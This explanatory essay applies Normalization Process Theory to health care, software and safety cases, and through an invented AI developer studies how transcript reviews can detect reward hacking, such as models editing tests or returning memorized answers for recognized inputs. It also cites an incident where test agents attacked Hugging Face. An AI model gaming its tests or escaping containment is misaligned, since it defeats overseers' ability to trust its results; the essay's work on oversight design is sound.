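Skill-set workability is how well the work suits the people who do it. In 2007, May and colleagues gave the examples of whether a doctor or a nurse should use an innovation and whether surgeons need extensive training to operate new equipment. The component also covers status and rewards, because people may object to a task that they consider beneath them or that belongs to another profession. May proposed that the practice should match an agreed set of skills at a recognizable place in the division of labour.

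Contextual integration is how far the organization supports the practice with money, time and authority, and changes its existing systems to make room for it. Managers have to decide who bears the costs and risks. May expected a practice to be more likely to become routine if it helps the organization get its work done.

He concluded that practices requiring radical changes to the division of labour are unlikely to become routine, even if organizations adopt them widely. He did not rank the components or assume that they matter equally, and left their relative importance to future studies. The model therefore cannot predict what will happen to a practice that people trust and can easily use but that nobody will pay for.

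### Blaming the design for a failure to carry it out

If people carry out a practice badly or only in part, it will probably have poor results, and they may blame its design. The organization may then abandon a practice that nobody had properly carried out, which May, Finch and Rapley consider one of the most important ways in which implementation fails. For example, someone who saw only the outcome figures from the OSCARSS trial might conclude that its method does not help carers, when staff may not have fully used it.

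Staff can have good reasons for not carrying out a practice. May, Finch and Rapley argue that it was rational to avoid the new work in the WISE trial because it would have created more demands than nurses had the capacity to meet.

Their warning is useful, but supporters of a failed practice can also use it as an excuse, claiming that people never did it properly. Without a record of what people did, nobody can show that this claim is wrong. If a practice works only with more time and staff than ordinary workplaces have, that is arguably a fault in its design. In 2007 May and colleagues noted that the normalization of a practice implies nothing about its effectiveness or quality. An evaluator therefore needs to find out both whether people carried out the practice and what happened when they did.

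### Online consultations in general practice

Telemedicine still has problems with collective action, more than twenty years after the research that led to NPT. *A theory-based analysis of the implementation of online asynchronous telemedicine platforms* (Leighton, Joseph-Williams and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of systems in which patients send their general practice an online form or message and someone there replies later. The studies appeared between January 2015 and November 2022. Nine were from the United Kingdom and five from the United States.

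In an earlier review, the same team had found that these consultations could be comparable to telephone and face-to-face ones. In the new review, they examined what helped or hindered general practices in using them. General practitioners (GPs) liked them for straightforward queries and for mental health problems. If GPs needed to follow up, they already had the patient's account. In two studies, patients found the systems easier than phoning for an appointment.

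But many patients on one platform said they had to play down their symptoms to avoid being told to call an ambulance. The GP may have received a less accurate account than the patient would have given by phone. Other patients found the questionnaires laborious and repetitive, or could not fit their problem into them. These are failures of interactional workability, because the form made it harder for patients to explain what was wrong.

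Some of the difficulties involved trust. One platform's antibiotic recommendations did not follow local or national guidelines. One patient in the review had expected only the GP to see her request and was surprised when a receptionist replied.

Practices also differed in whether clinicians or administrators sorted the incoming requests. Giving administrators this job could relieve the clinicians, but it added to the administrators' workload. At one practice, staff came to an understanding not to disturb a colleague dealing with online requests.

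The platforms often fitted poorly with the practices' other systems. In one study, information did not pass properly from the platform to patients' clinical records. In another, the system texted patients an appointment confirmation whenever staff added an online consultation to a GP's list, and staff had to find a way to stop these texts.

One practice had allowed for three online consultations in a ten-minute slot but later reduced this to one. At that rate, an online consultation saves the patient a journey but takes as much of the GP's time as a ten-minute appointment. Leighton and colleagues report that staff were less satisfied than patients because they had not seen the reduction in work they expected.

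The review catalogues problems well but cannot show which ones would cause a practice to give up. One study found that practices did not plan to continue with online consultations after the COVID-19 pandemic. Either the extra work or the end of restrictions on seeing patients in person could explain this. Only one researcher extracted the data, though colleagues checked the findings. The search ended in November 2022, so some of the platforms have probably changed. Leighton and colleagues also acknowledge that using NPT may have led them to miss factors that do not fit it.

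### An agile method that a company abandoned

Carroll and Conboy (2020) applied the theory to software development in *Applying Normalization Process Theory to Explain Large-Scale Agile Transformations*. Agile methods rely on small teams that organize much of their own work and release software in small, frequent steps. Companies that like the results in one team often try to extend the methods to the whole organization.

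Carroll and Conboy studied FinanceCo, their name for a financial company with about 1,250 employees in the United States, Ireland, India and China. The company had adopted Spotify's way of organizing developers into teams called "squads" that belong to larger "tribes". The researchers interviewed 11 people in one team, from junior engineers to a senior vice president, as well as a manager at Spotify. They also had access to meetings and company records. They sorted their findings under NPT's mechanisms and components.

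The method did not fit well with writing software. A senior engineer said that meetings and "meaningless things" left less time for coding, and that the team had slowed down. Some parts worked better. Squads used a common tool to track their work and turned wall space into whiteboards, and other squads were less resistant when they tried the same things.

At first, training and new performance measures gave the team confidence in the method. Later, engineers could not see what their improvements contributed to the wider change. The measures showed that the engineers were getting faster, but one engineer asked whether faster was better. The senior vice president said that executives had no training in managing the change as a whole.

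Members of a squad sat together and shared skills, but a junior engineer thought individuals had become less accountable. A whole tribe was now responsible for certain pieces of work, and when something was late, teams could pass the blame to one another. In terms of contextual integration, following the method strictly helped some teams and hindered others, depending on their experience and how far individuals accepted the change.

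FinanceCo eventually abandoned the method. Problems with collective action may have contributed, but engineers also told Carroll and Conboy that they did not know why the company was changing or how the method differed from what they had done before. With one team, a dozen interviews and no comparison, the study cannot separate these causes. Carroll and Conboy call their results preliminary and support most components with only one or two quotations.

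FinanceCo also seems to have given the Spotify model a proper try. Carroll and Conboy suggest that the team may have relied too much on following the method as prescribed. The manager at Spotify told them that the model had worked for Spotify but was not designed for every organization. It may have been a poor choice for FinanceCo.

### Warnings from a static analyser at Facebook

Facebook engineers' experience with Infer gives clearer evidence about how a practice fits into people's work. Infer is a static analyser, a program that checks other programs for faults by examining their source code without running them. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano and colleagues (2019) describe what happened when they changed how engineers received Infer's warnings.

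At first, Infer ran every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers they thought best able to resolve them. The engineers acted on almost none. The team had worked hard to reduce false alarms and believed that these made up less than 20 per cent of the warnings, so false alarms probably were not the reason.

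The team then set Infer to run whenever an engineer submitted a change for code review, in which colleagues check new code before it joins the main codebase. Its warnings now appeared as comments in the tool where the engineer and reviewers were already discussing the change. Engineers fixed over 70 per cent of the issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. When Facebook announced it was making Infer's code public, it put the recent figure at around 80 per cent. The figure was about 50 per cent for a later analysis of faults that arise when parts of a program run at the same time.

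Engineers explained that a warning from the nightly list made them put aside their current problem to understand another, possibly unrelated one. During code review, they already had the relevant code in mind. Speed mattered for the same reason, so the team aimed for Infer to take 15 to 20 minutes on average. They thought that after an hour or more, its comments could come too late to be useful.

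Distefano and colleagues do not use NPT, so describing this as an improvement in interactional workability is an inference. Relational integration probably mattered too. In an earlier account, summarized in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015), the Infer team described getting programmers to respond as a social challenge, because programmers had to come to trust the analyser and see it as helpful.

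The difference between almost zero and 70 per cent is large, but it was reported by the team that built the tool and was not measured in a controlled trial. The nightly list led to only 20 or 30 assignments. It also covered faults already in the app, whereas during code review Infer normally reported only faults that the new change would introduce. Engineers may be more willing to correct code they are about to submit than code that has been in use for months. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the kind of fault rather than where the warning appeared.

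Facebook's experience with another analyser, Zoncolan, suggests that a separate list can work if reading it is part of someone's job. Zoncolan looks for security and privacy faults, and security engineers regularly review its alarms for the whole codebase. Distefano and colleagues report that, over six months, this list helped detect 122 severe faults, while checks during code review prevented another 211.

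Zoncolan also matches work to skills, so ordinary engineers do not have to judge alarms that require specialist knowledge. During code review, it comments directly to the author only for types of alarm that have proved very reliable. Alarms that need an expert go to an on-call security engineer, who has limited time but can block the change and help the author rewrite it. Less certain alarms are left for the full list.

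### When the transcript review delays a run

The invented developer must decide who can read its transcripts. If a model edits a test, a reader needs to know enough about the program to tell an honest correction from a trick. Following Facebook's example, readers could handle clear cases themselves and pass doubtful ones to a member of the safety team. This would also help maintain engineers' trust in the review, which they may stop taking seriously if readers hold back several checkpoints over false alarms.

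The company can also work out in advance when the review will cause a delay. A reader could finish the 17 hours of reading in each review in two days only if they had no other work. Suppose instead that each reader can spend four hours a day on it, and that the checkpoint already has to wait two working days after a run ends for the company's automatic evaluations. The review causes no delay if the readers finish within those two days.

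The number of working days is the number of transcripts multiplied by the minutes per transcript, divided by the minutes of reading that all the readers together can do in a day. For a sample of 200:

| Readers | Days needed at 5 minutes per transcript | Days needed at 10 minutes per transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

One reader would delay the checkpoint by more than two days. A reader and a deputy could read 192 transcripts in the two days, just short of the full sample. Three readers would finish in time. But if the company starts training its models on longer tasks and each transcript takes ten minutes to read, three readers will no longer finish in time, and the company would need five even though the rule has not changed.

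The readers' workload also depends on how many runs finish each week. Three readers have 60 hours a week between them, enough for three reviews at five minutes per transcript but not for four. If four runs finish every week, the readers fall behind by nearly seven hours a week and are a whole review behind within three weeks.

A team can shorten the delay by starting to read before the run ends. During a ten-day run, a reader could read 20 transcripts a day in less than two hours and have only the last 20 left at the end. The total work is the same, so this doesn't help a team with too many runs. Transcripts from the first few days are also less informative about the checkpoint that the next team will receive, because the model changes during training.

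If the company does nothing, the readers will probably start to skim. Suppose one transcript in a hundred contains reward hacking. A reader who checks 200 at random and recognizes every case has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. A hurried reader who checks only 50 and misses half the cases has a 22 per cent chance. After a few months of mostly clean reports, the head of research might decide that the readers never find anything and cancel the review. To guard against that mistake, readers could record in each report how many transcripts they checked and how long it took.

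## Reflexive monitoring: judging and changing the practice

Reflexive monitoring means judging a practice and changing it. At the invented company, readers may record how many transcripts they checked and how long it took, but somebody still has to use those records to judge whether the review is any good. Some monitoring happens without being organized, because people form opinions about their work anyway. In *Normalisation Process Theory*, May, Finch and Rapley argue that a practice is unlikely to become routine without reflexive monitoring, because nobody would correct its errors.

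### The four components

Systematization is the work of collecting information about a practice's effects and getting it to the people who need it. The enhanced recovery programme could no longer do this once its special funding ran out.

Communal appraisal is the work of deciding as a group whether the practice is worthwhile. The hospital teams in the MAGIC programme did this at their six-monthly meetings. The group can also be informal, such as a few colleagues discussing the practice after a shift.

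Individual appraisal is each person's judgement, based mostly on experience, of how the practice affects their own work. The tonsillectomy nurse appraised the Option Grid this way when she found that it did not lengthen her appointments.

Reconfiguration is the work of changing the practice, or how one uses it, as a result of these judgements. One general practice did this by allowing fewer online consultations in each slot.

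The judgements can conflict, as they did at FinanceCo over whether working faster was an improvement. May, Finch and Rapley urge evaluators to ask whose appraisal leads to changes, since managers may be pleased with a practice that gives patients or carers extra work.

### How a negative judgement spreads

If people keep judging a practice negatively, the other three kinds of work suffer too, according to May, Finch and Rapley.

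Suppose the nurses on a ward decide that a new form achieves nothing. The nurse who used to remind her colleagues about it stops, which weakens cognitive participation. The others fill it in from memory at the end of the shift, so collective action gets worse. New staff come to see the form as paperwork for managers, which weakens coherence. By then the form really is useless, and the nurses can cite the results to support their judgment, whether or not it was right at first.

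Good results can also win over sceptics, but somebody has to collect them and show them to people. This work is easy to neglect, and reflexive monitoring was the weakest of the four mechanisms in the MOVE trial.

### Reviewing the deaths of mothers and babies in Uganda

In Uganda, the new practice was to review maternal and perinatal deaths and learn from them. Staff investigate in detail why a woman died during pregnancy or soon afterwards, or why a baby was stillborn or died in the first week of life. They look for medical, social and other causes, and recommend changes that could prevent similar deaths.

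In 2008, the Ugandan Ministry of Health required facilities at every level from larger health centres to regional hospitals to report and review these deaths. As of 2011, health facilities were failing to report 87 per cent of them to the ministry, according to *Using normalisation process theory (NPT) to explore implementation* (Walugembe, Plamondon and colleagues, 2024).

*Exploring variations in the implementation of a health system level policy intervention* (Walugembe, Plamondon and colleagues, 2024) is the main report of the same research. The researchers interviewed 48 people in 2018 and 2019, including health workers at ten facilities, ministry officials and staff of international agencies. Six facilities were in districts near the top of a national league table of health performance, and four were in districts near the bottom.

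Staff at all the facilities that held reviews considered them useful. They credited the reviews with fewer deaths, greater vigilance and better teamwork. Some also complained of exhaustion, extra work and delays in attending to patients, or said colleagues took criticism as blame. Others said the reviews no longer affected them because they had become routine.

The facilities differed more in what they changed. In the top districts, staff reported hiring people, moving meeting times, buying equipment and improving ambulance services. Additions there included a maternity operating theatre, a blood bank and an oxygen plant. The facilities in the bottom districts reported far less, mainly a nursery, neonatal intensive care, a review committee and a better admission form. Most expected changes to come later.

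Learning often stopped when hospitals needed help from higher levels of the health system. In both groups of districts, the most common complaint was that the ministry gave little or no feedback on the reviews. A hospital can reschedule a meeting itself, but it cannot end a national blood shortage or make distant clinics refer patients sooner. A ministry official admitted that there was no system for tracking actions and that "the immediate response is still missing".

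Learning never began in other places, where some facilities had not started reviews ten years after the ministry required them and some had a backlog of deaths nobody had examined. Staff also had reason to be afraid, because police had taken medical records and interrogated health workers, and some workers had been suspended. One interviewee from an agency or professional association said that when someone dies, "the health worker becomes the victim".

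Fear may also have affected which deaths staff reported. An interviewee in a bottom district recalled that staff used to report only babies who had died some time before delivery, leaving out those who died during birth or in the following week. Walugembe and colleagues attribute this to staff not knowing how to classify deaths, but fear of blame is at least as plausible, because the missing deaths were the ones most likely to raise questions about the staff's own care. The interviewee said that reporting had since improved.

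The study cannot show that better appraisal caused the greater changes in the top districts. Outside organizations supported most of the facilities there and none in the bottom districts, so money may explain much of the difference. The researchers could not always check what staff told them against documents. They also counted holding death reviews as one way staff evaluated the policy, but a hospital can review every death without asking whether its reviews prevent any. Walugembe and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of health facilities in four African countries in which fewer than half could show that the reviews had changed anything.

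### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Ugandan health workers already saw a death as a bad sign. In other cases, people examine a warning sign carefully but gradually come to regard it as normal, accepting an unsafe practice because no disaster has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger.

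Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to stop hot gas from escaping. After some flights, engineers found that the gas had eroded the rings. They could not observe the rings during a flight, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, so they examined the damage afterwards and tried to prevent it, for example with heat-resistant putty. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* reports that a second ring stopped the gas each time, so the shuttle kept returning, and that NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

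Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why erosion on shuttle flights did not alarm people more. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others became so common that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion was no threat.

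Shortly before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying at temperatures below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

NASA's 24 shuttle launches without such a failure were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row. The earlier flights were also a poor guide to a launch in such cold weather.

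Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a four-tier process in which participants were supposed to challenge the engineers' assessments. But the reviewers depended on information from the project groups that had already judged the erosion acceptable, and in Vaughan's word they "ratified" that judgement. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, but the internal safety staff relied on NASA for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected infrequently.

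All four components of reflexive monitoring are recognizable in Vaughan's account, though she does not use NPT. NASA collected information after every flight, engineers and review panels judged it, and the agency changed its practice in response, in part by relaxing its standard for acceptable damage until the damage fell within it.

Vaughan had expected to find managers knowingly breaking the rules, but the records showed people who followed every rule and were convinced that they had therefore done all they could for safety. NASA made many changes after the disaster, but its safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw, and some of the improvements did not last. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth because insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights, all of which had returned safely.

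### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the organizations building AI are predisposed to the same kind of drift. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. From these cases and earlier research, they draw four causes of drift. They call these causes mechanisms, but the causes are unrelated to NPT's four mechanisms.

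Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. People at NASA once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues believe that commercial competition and US-China rivalry have put AI safety staff in the same position.

False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, the developer may conclude that both the model and the tests are sound. That makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even if it is more capable.

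Structural secrecy contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators dealt with routine faults informally and nobody analysed them. At an AI developer, safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a researcher's concern may never affect a release decision.

Independent oversight eroded most obviously at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. AI developers likewise write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide what to do about the results.

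The case for weak independent oversight is the most convincing of the four, because anyone can check the published frameworks to see who is responsible for what. The evidence on production pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to support their claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, but three of them date from 2018 or earlier. Those works may explain why companies would race, but they cannot show how today's developers make decisions. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. That incident was a failure of containment, which could happen with or without years of gradual drift.

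Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical" and say that the conditions they describe are consistent with normalization of deviance, "but consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies and the companies have revised their policies, but both would also happen at organizations that were learning under difficult conditions. All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often drift leads to one. People who work on AI safety are also more aware of such risks than staff at NASA or Boeing were, though Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness alone does not prevent drift.

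As a partial test, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of developers' safety policies. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. This is worth trying, but learning and drift will be hard to separate, because a rival's powerful new model is a competitive threat and may also reveal something new about risk.

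NPT explains how a practice becomes routine, but it cannot establish whether the practice is a good one. Flying the space shuttle with damaged O-rings was routine, for example. In health care, May, Finch and Rapley warn that a design that ignores race may normalize inequitable practices. Similarly, if a developer's staff review transcripts after every run without being reminded, the review has become embedded, but it may not make the models any safer.

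### After fifty clean reviews

Suppose the invented company's readers have reviewed fifty runs, with 200 random transcripts from each, and have found no reward hacking. If they recognize every case they see, finding none in 10,000 transcripts means the average rate across those runs is probably below 0.03 per cent. But readers who could not recognize reward hacking at all would have produced the same fifty reports, so another report like these would not help show whether the readers can recognize it.

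Carelessness alone would probably not produce such a record. If one transcript in a hundred contained reward hacking, the readers would have to miss about 97 per cent of the cases to have even a 5 per cent chance of fifty clean reviews. Tired people do not usually miss that many, but people looking for the wrong thing might. The readers may have learned to spot a model that rewrites its tests, while newer models instead write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers.

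The company can test how reliably its readers recognize reward hacking by planting known cases. Someone who isn't a reader could hide one transcript with reward hacking in each of the next twenty samples. The readers would know that cases are sometimes planted, but not when. If they find all twenty, they probably recognize at least 86 per cent of cases like those. If they find only eight, the company has to reconsider the fifty clean reports. The planted cases should include newly invented tricks as well as old ones, because the result applies only to the kinds of trick tested.

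The person who plants the cases should not report to the manager whose checkpoint is waiting. Punishing readers for their misses would also be a mistake. The company needs to know what its readers cannot see, and people who expect blame may start to hide problems, as in Uganda.

The definition of reward hacking may also have changed. Perhaps an early reader reported a model for writing special code to pass a single test, and the safety team decided it did no harm in that case. Later readers may then have seen the same thing more often and stopped reporting it. To check for this, somebody could reread a few early and recent samples using the original written definition. If the recent ones contain behaviour that the first readers would have reported, the reviews are clean only because the standard has changed. There may be a good reason for the new standard, but someone should be able to say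 who decided on it and why.

Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past successes as "precedent rather than proof" and gathering new evidence for each more capable generation of models. For the transcript review, that would mean planting new cases whenever the model or its training tasks change substantially. The company should also recheck the old samples whenever another team finds reward hacking in a checkpoint that had passed review. If the sample contained it, the readers need better training or a better definition, and if not, the sample may have been too small.

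## Context and outcomes: two trials compared

Suppose the invented company gives its transcript-review rule to two teams. A year later, one team still reads a sample after every run and the other has stopped. NPT's four mechanisms can describe this difference, for example as a lack of commitment to the reading in the second team, but the reason may lie in each team's working conditions. *Normalisation Process Theory* has four constructs for context and four for outcomes, and applies them to two randomized trials, MOVE and WISE.

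The context constructs have less support than the mechanisms. In 2020 Carl May gathered 149 statements from the theory's papers to write the coding manual. He cut them to 38 constructs, but none covered context, so he went back to the statements and picked out four that did. According to May and colleagues, he then tried these four on 36 interviews from a study of end-of-life care in British hospitals and found that they worked well. May was testing constructs he had chosen himself, and the test could show that they were usable for sorting interviews but not that they explain why practices succeed.

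### Four constructs for context

May, Finch and Rapley use "context" to mean the social relations and arrangements around a practice, which people keep remaking as they work, rather than the place where the practice happens. For example, a clinic's context includes the length of its appointments and the nurses' idea of what an appointment is for.

Strategic intention concerns how people plan what a practice is for, whom it should serve and how to introduce it. Managers do much of this planning, but front-line staff also have intentions, since they decide whether to take up a practice or argue against it. May, Finch and Rapley trace many later problems to plans that did not match. The invented company would have such a mismatch if its staff still wanted different things from the review.

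Adaptive execution is what people do to make a practice workable once they are using it. The transcript readers would be doing this if they started reading before a run ended.

Negotiated capacity concerns the room people can make for a practice within their existing work. They may have to bargain for money or hours, or change who does what. May, Finch and Rapley distinguish having a resource from having enough of it. For example, a reader with two free hours a week has some capacity but cannot finish a 17-hour review before the next team needs the checkpoint.

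Reframing organizational logics means changing shared assumptions about what counts as good and proper work. If engineers judge a week by how many runs finished on time, they will see reading transcripts as a delay, however well they understand why it is done.

The definitions are still changing. For strategic intention, May and colleagues told researchers in 2022 to ask how contexts shape the planning of an intervention, whereas the 2026 paper defines the term by how people shape that planning. Two researchers who follow different versions could reasonably sort the same interview differently.

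### Four outcomes

The outcome constructs describe what has changed as a result of people's work:

- Intervention performance is the change in what people do.
- Relational restructuring is the change in how they are organized and deal with one another.
- Normative restructuring is the change in the norms, rules and resources that govern their work.
- Sustainment, or normalization, means that the practice has become part of ordinary work.

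None of these is an improvement in anyone's health, which an evaluator has to measure separately.

May, Finch and Rapley see outcomes as changes to the context. Once nurses use a new form at every visit, the form is part of the setting that the next innovation has to fit. This makes sense, but it makes cause and effect harder to separate. If managers provide more time for a practice after it has started to work, the extra time is both an outcome and a condition for what happens next. An evaluator would need to record when each change happened.

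### How far a practice can bend and a setting can stretch

Two further terms, plasticity and elasticity, describe the fit between a practice and its setting. Plasticity is the extent to which users can adapt an intervention to their conditions, and elasticity is the extent to which a setting can make room for it. The corresponding terms in the coding manual are adaptive execution and negotiated capacity.

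A flexible practice can partly make up for an inflexible setting, and vice versa. If a new assessment takes thirty minutes and a clinic's appointments last twenty, staff can shorten the assessment or the clinic can lengthen the appointments. If neither is possible, staff will probably skip the assessment, even if they think it is worthwhile.

May, Finch and Rapley say that rigidly specified interventions often fail in organizations that keep changing, and that interventions last more often when they give users more discretion. But users can also use that discretion to remove the part that was meant to produce the benefit. In the example, the clinic could cut the assessment to two minutes, which would make it fit easily, but it might no longer assess anything.

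### MOVE: asking new mothers about violence

In the Australian state of Victoria, maternal and child health nurses see more than 95 per cent of recent mothers and their babies. In 2009 the state government required these nurses to ask every mother about domestic violence when her baby was four weeks old. *Maternal and child health nurse screening and care for mothers* (Taft, Hooker and colleagues, 2015) compared this procedure with one that nurses had helped to design.

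The trial was cluster-randomized, which means it compared whole groups, in this case teams of nurses. It involved eight teams in north-west Melbourne, with 163 nurses at 91 centres. Four teams used the new model and four provided the usual care. May, Finch and Rapley mention only four teams, which is the number in each arm. MOVE reused the random allocation of the same eight teams from an earlier trial, but reversed the two groups.

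Before the trial, four nurses from the intervention teams met the researchers for a whole day each month over six months. Between meetings, the nurses discussed the ideas with their teams. The resulting model had nurse mentors, liaison workers from domestic violence services, clinical guidelines and a checklist that mothers filled in themselves.

The checklist covered common problems such as backache as well as violence. A mother could complete it while the nurse looked after the baby, and decide for herself what to disclose. The nurses also wanted to ask at three or four months, later than the government required. By then the partner was less likely to be at the appointment, and the mother had had time to recover from the birth and get to know the nurse. Three teams added a special visit at three months and had to find local government money for it. The fourth added 15 minutes to its routine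 four-month visit.

The nurses used this model for a year from April 2010, and the researchers followed the teams' records for two more years. The table gives some of the results. A risk ratio is the rate in the MOVE teams divided by the rate in the comparison teams. If the range in brackets includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | MOVE teams | Comparison teams | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
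|---|---|---|---|
| Routine four-month screening, year 1 | 36.5% | 23.5% | 1.56 (0.96–2.52) |
| Routine four-month screening, year 3 | 29.0% | 35.9% | 0.80 (0.52–1.23) |
| Safety planning, year 1 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.95 (1.11–7.82) |
| Safety planning, year 2 | 5.1% | 1.5% | 3.37 (1.24–9.19) |
| Safety planning, year 3 | 5.9% | 1.4% | 4.22 (1.64–10.9) |
| Referral to other services, year 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.03 (0.60–1.79) |

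May, Finch and Rapley describe screening with the checklist as much higher in the intervention arm, at 63.1 per cent against 23.5 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The 63.1 per cent is the share of consultations in the MOVE teams at which nurses completed a checklist (2,771 of 4,393, more than half of them at the three-month visits). The comparison teams had no checklist, and the 23.5 per cent is their rate of routine screening at four months. On that measure the MOVE teams' rate was 36.5 per cent, and Taft and colleagues conclude that the model did not increase routine screening. The 63.1 per cent is still good evidence that nurses used the checklist.

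By the third year, the comparison teams recorded more screening at four months than the MOVE teams, though this difference could also be due to chance. The state did not collect data on three-month visits, so some of the MOVE teams' screening may have been missing from the records.

The trial's most impressive result was in safety planning, in which the nurse discusses with a woman how she could protect herself and her children. The difference between the arms remained two years after the trial ended. It is less certain that the difference was growing, because the ranges for the three years overlap a great deal. The figures also begin with the first year of the trial, so the two groups may have differed before it started.

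Hooker, Small and colleagues (2015) based their process evaluation, *Applying normalization process theory to understand implementation of a family violence screening*, on two surveys of nurses and 23 interviews. Among the intervention nurses who answered the survey, 96 per cent had used the checklist. One team leader said her nurses chose to keep using it when they no longer had to. Taft and colleagues put the proportion who reported still using it at 81 per cent.

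Other parts of the model worked less well. Only 38 per cent of nurses used the mentors early in the trial, though this later rose to 52 per cent. Many nurses worked alone and found it easier to telephone a friend at a nearby centre. One liaison worker served three teams, while the other worked with a single team, which achieved the best results for screening and safety planning. Taft and colleagues suggest that closer support may have helped, but that team could have done better for many other reasons. With only four teams in each arm, it could also have had a large effect on the average.

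About 65 per cent of intervention nurses said they received no useful feedback on this work. Team leaders did not audit the nurses' notes, and some did not realize they were supposed to monitor the work, although the guidelines recommended it. This may be why nobody dealt with the low number of referrals. Fewer than half the nurses in either arm thought that domestic violence services responded well to referrals. Taft and colleagues add that some women may not want or be ready for a referral.

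### WISE: helping patients to manage long-term conditions

WISE took place in a deprived part of north-west England between 2009 and 2012. Its aim was for general practices to help people with diabetes, chronic lung disease or irritable bowel syndrome manage their own conditions. Kennedy, Bower and colleagues (2013) report its results in *Implementation of self management support for long term conditions*.

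Doctors, nurses and administrative staff attended a three-hour training session, and the clinicians then attended another. The local primary care trust, then the body responsible for general practice in the area, employed the two trainers. The staff also received three tools: a form called PRISMS, which patients could use to set out their problems and priorities before discussing them with a clinician, guidebooks about each condition, and an online directory of local services.

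May, Finch and Rapley say that the trial had 43 general practices, and the abstract of the trial report gives the same number. According to the body of the report, however, the researchers randomized 44 practices, and three withdrew from the training arm before data collection. That left 41, with 19 in the training arm and 22 in the comparison arm. The researchers had originally planned the trial for an area with 43 eligible practices, which may explain the error.

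The trial recruited 5,599 patients, and 4,076 of them completed the questionnaire at twelve months. By then the arms did not differ significantly in shared decision making, patients' confidence in managing their condition or quality of life, or in secondary outcomes such as energy and psychological wellbeing. The trial was large enough to rule out more than a small average benefit.

Ninety per cent of eligible staff attended the first training session and 82 per cent the second, and most rated both positively. Afterwards, no general practice would free up time for follow-up sessions, and only one let the researchers check how staff were using the method. In the trial report, Kennedy and colleagues say the failure occurred when staff were supposed to put their training into practice.

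### Why nurses used one form and avoided the other

The MOVE checklist and the PRISMS form were both sheets of paper on which a patient could raise a problem that the nurse might not have asked about. Nearly all the MOVE nurses who responded had used the checklist, while 42 per cent of the WISE clinicians who responded had never used PRISMS. The response rate in WISE was only 48 per cent, so actual use may have been lower.

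The trials differed in who planned the work. The MOVE nurses helped to choose the checklist's questions and decide when to use it, and May, Finch and Rapley think this gave nurses licence to adapt it later. In WISE, senior managers at the primary care trust were committed, but this did not extend far down the organization. *Implementation of a self-management support approach (WISE) across a health system* (Kennedy, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) found that middle managers were not involved and that the project belonged to a different directorate from the one that commissioned services. The researchers had tried out the training with two general practices and revised it, but the nurses who would use PRISMS still had much less influence than the MOVE nurses.

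Only four of the MOVE nurses attended the design meetings, so having a say in the design cannot be the whole explanation. Hooker and colleagues found that these four understood the model best, while new and relief staff were less sure of it. Most of the other nurses must have taken to the checklist for other reasons, such as hearing about it from colleagues or finding it easy to use.

The MOVE form was easier to fit into an appointment than PRISMS. Mothers filled it in during a visit that was either devoted to their own health or 15 minutes longer than usual. PRISMS had to share a ten-minute appointment with other business, and nurses often did not have the forms to hand. Using it properly also required the patient to think about it in advance and the clinician to take up whatever the patient had written. In the theory's terms, the MOVE teams, unlike the English nurses, had negotiated some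 capacity.

Much of the English nurses' time was already committed to other tasks. Under a national scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, general practices earned money for carrying out and recording certain clinical work, such as checks on patients with diabetes, but nothing for helping patients manage their own condition. May, Finch and Rapley conclude that ways of working that such a scheme does not cover face a "near-insurmountable" barrier. This conclusion is too strong, because every general practice in the trial worked under the scheme, which left no group without it for comparison.

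The trial allows a partial check, because the scheme paid for diabetes and lung disease care but not for irritable bowel syndrome. If paid tasks had simply crowded WISE out of the appointment, WISE might have done better for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, but it did not. The pay scheme may still have contributed by drawing nurses' time away from those patients altogether. However, the result suggests that paying for the new work might not have been enough to make WISE succeed.

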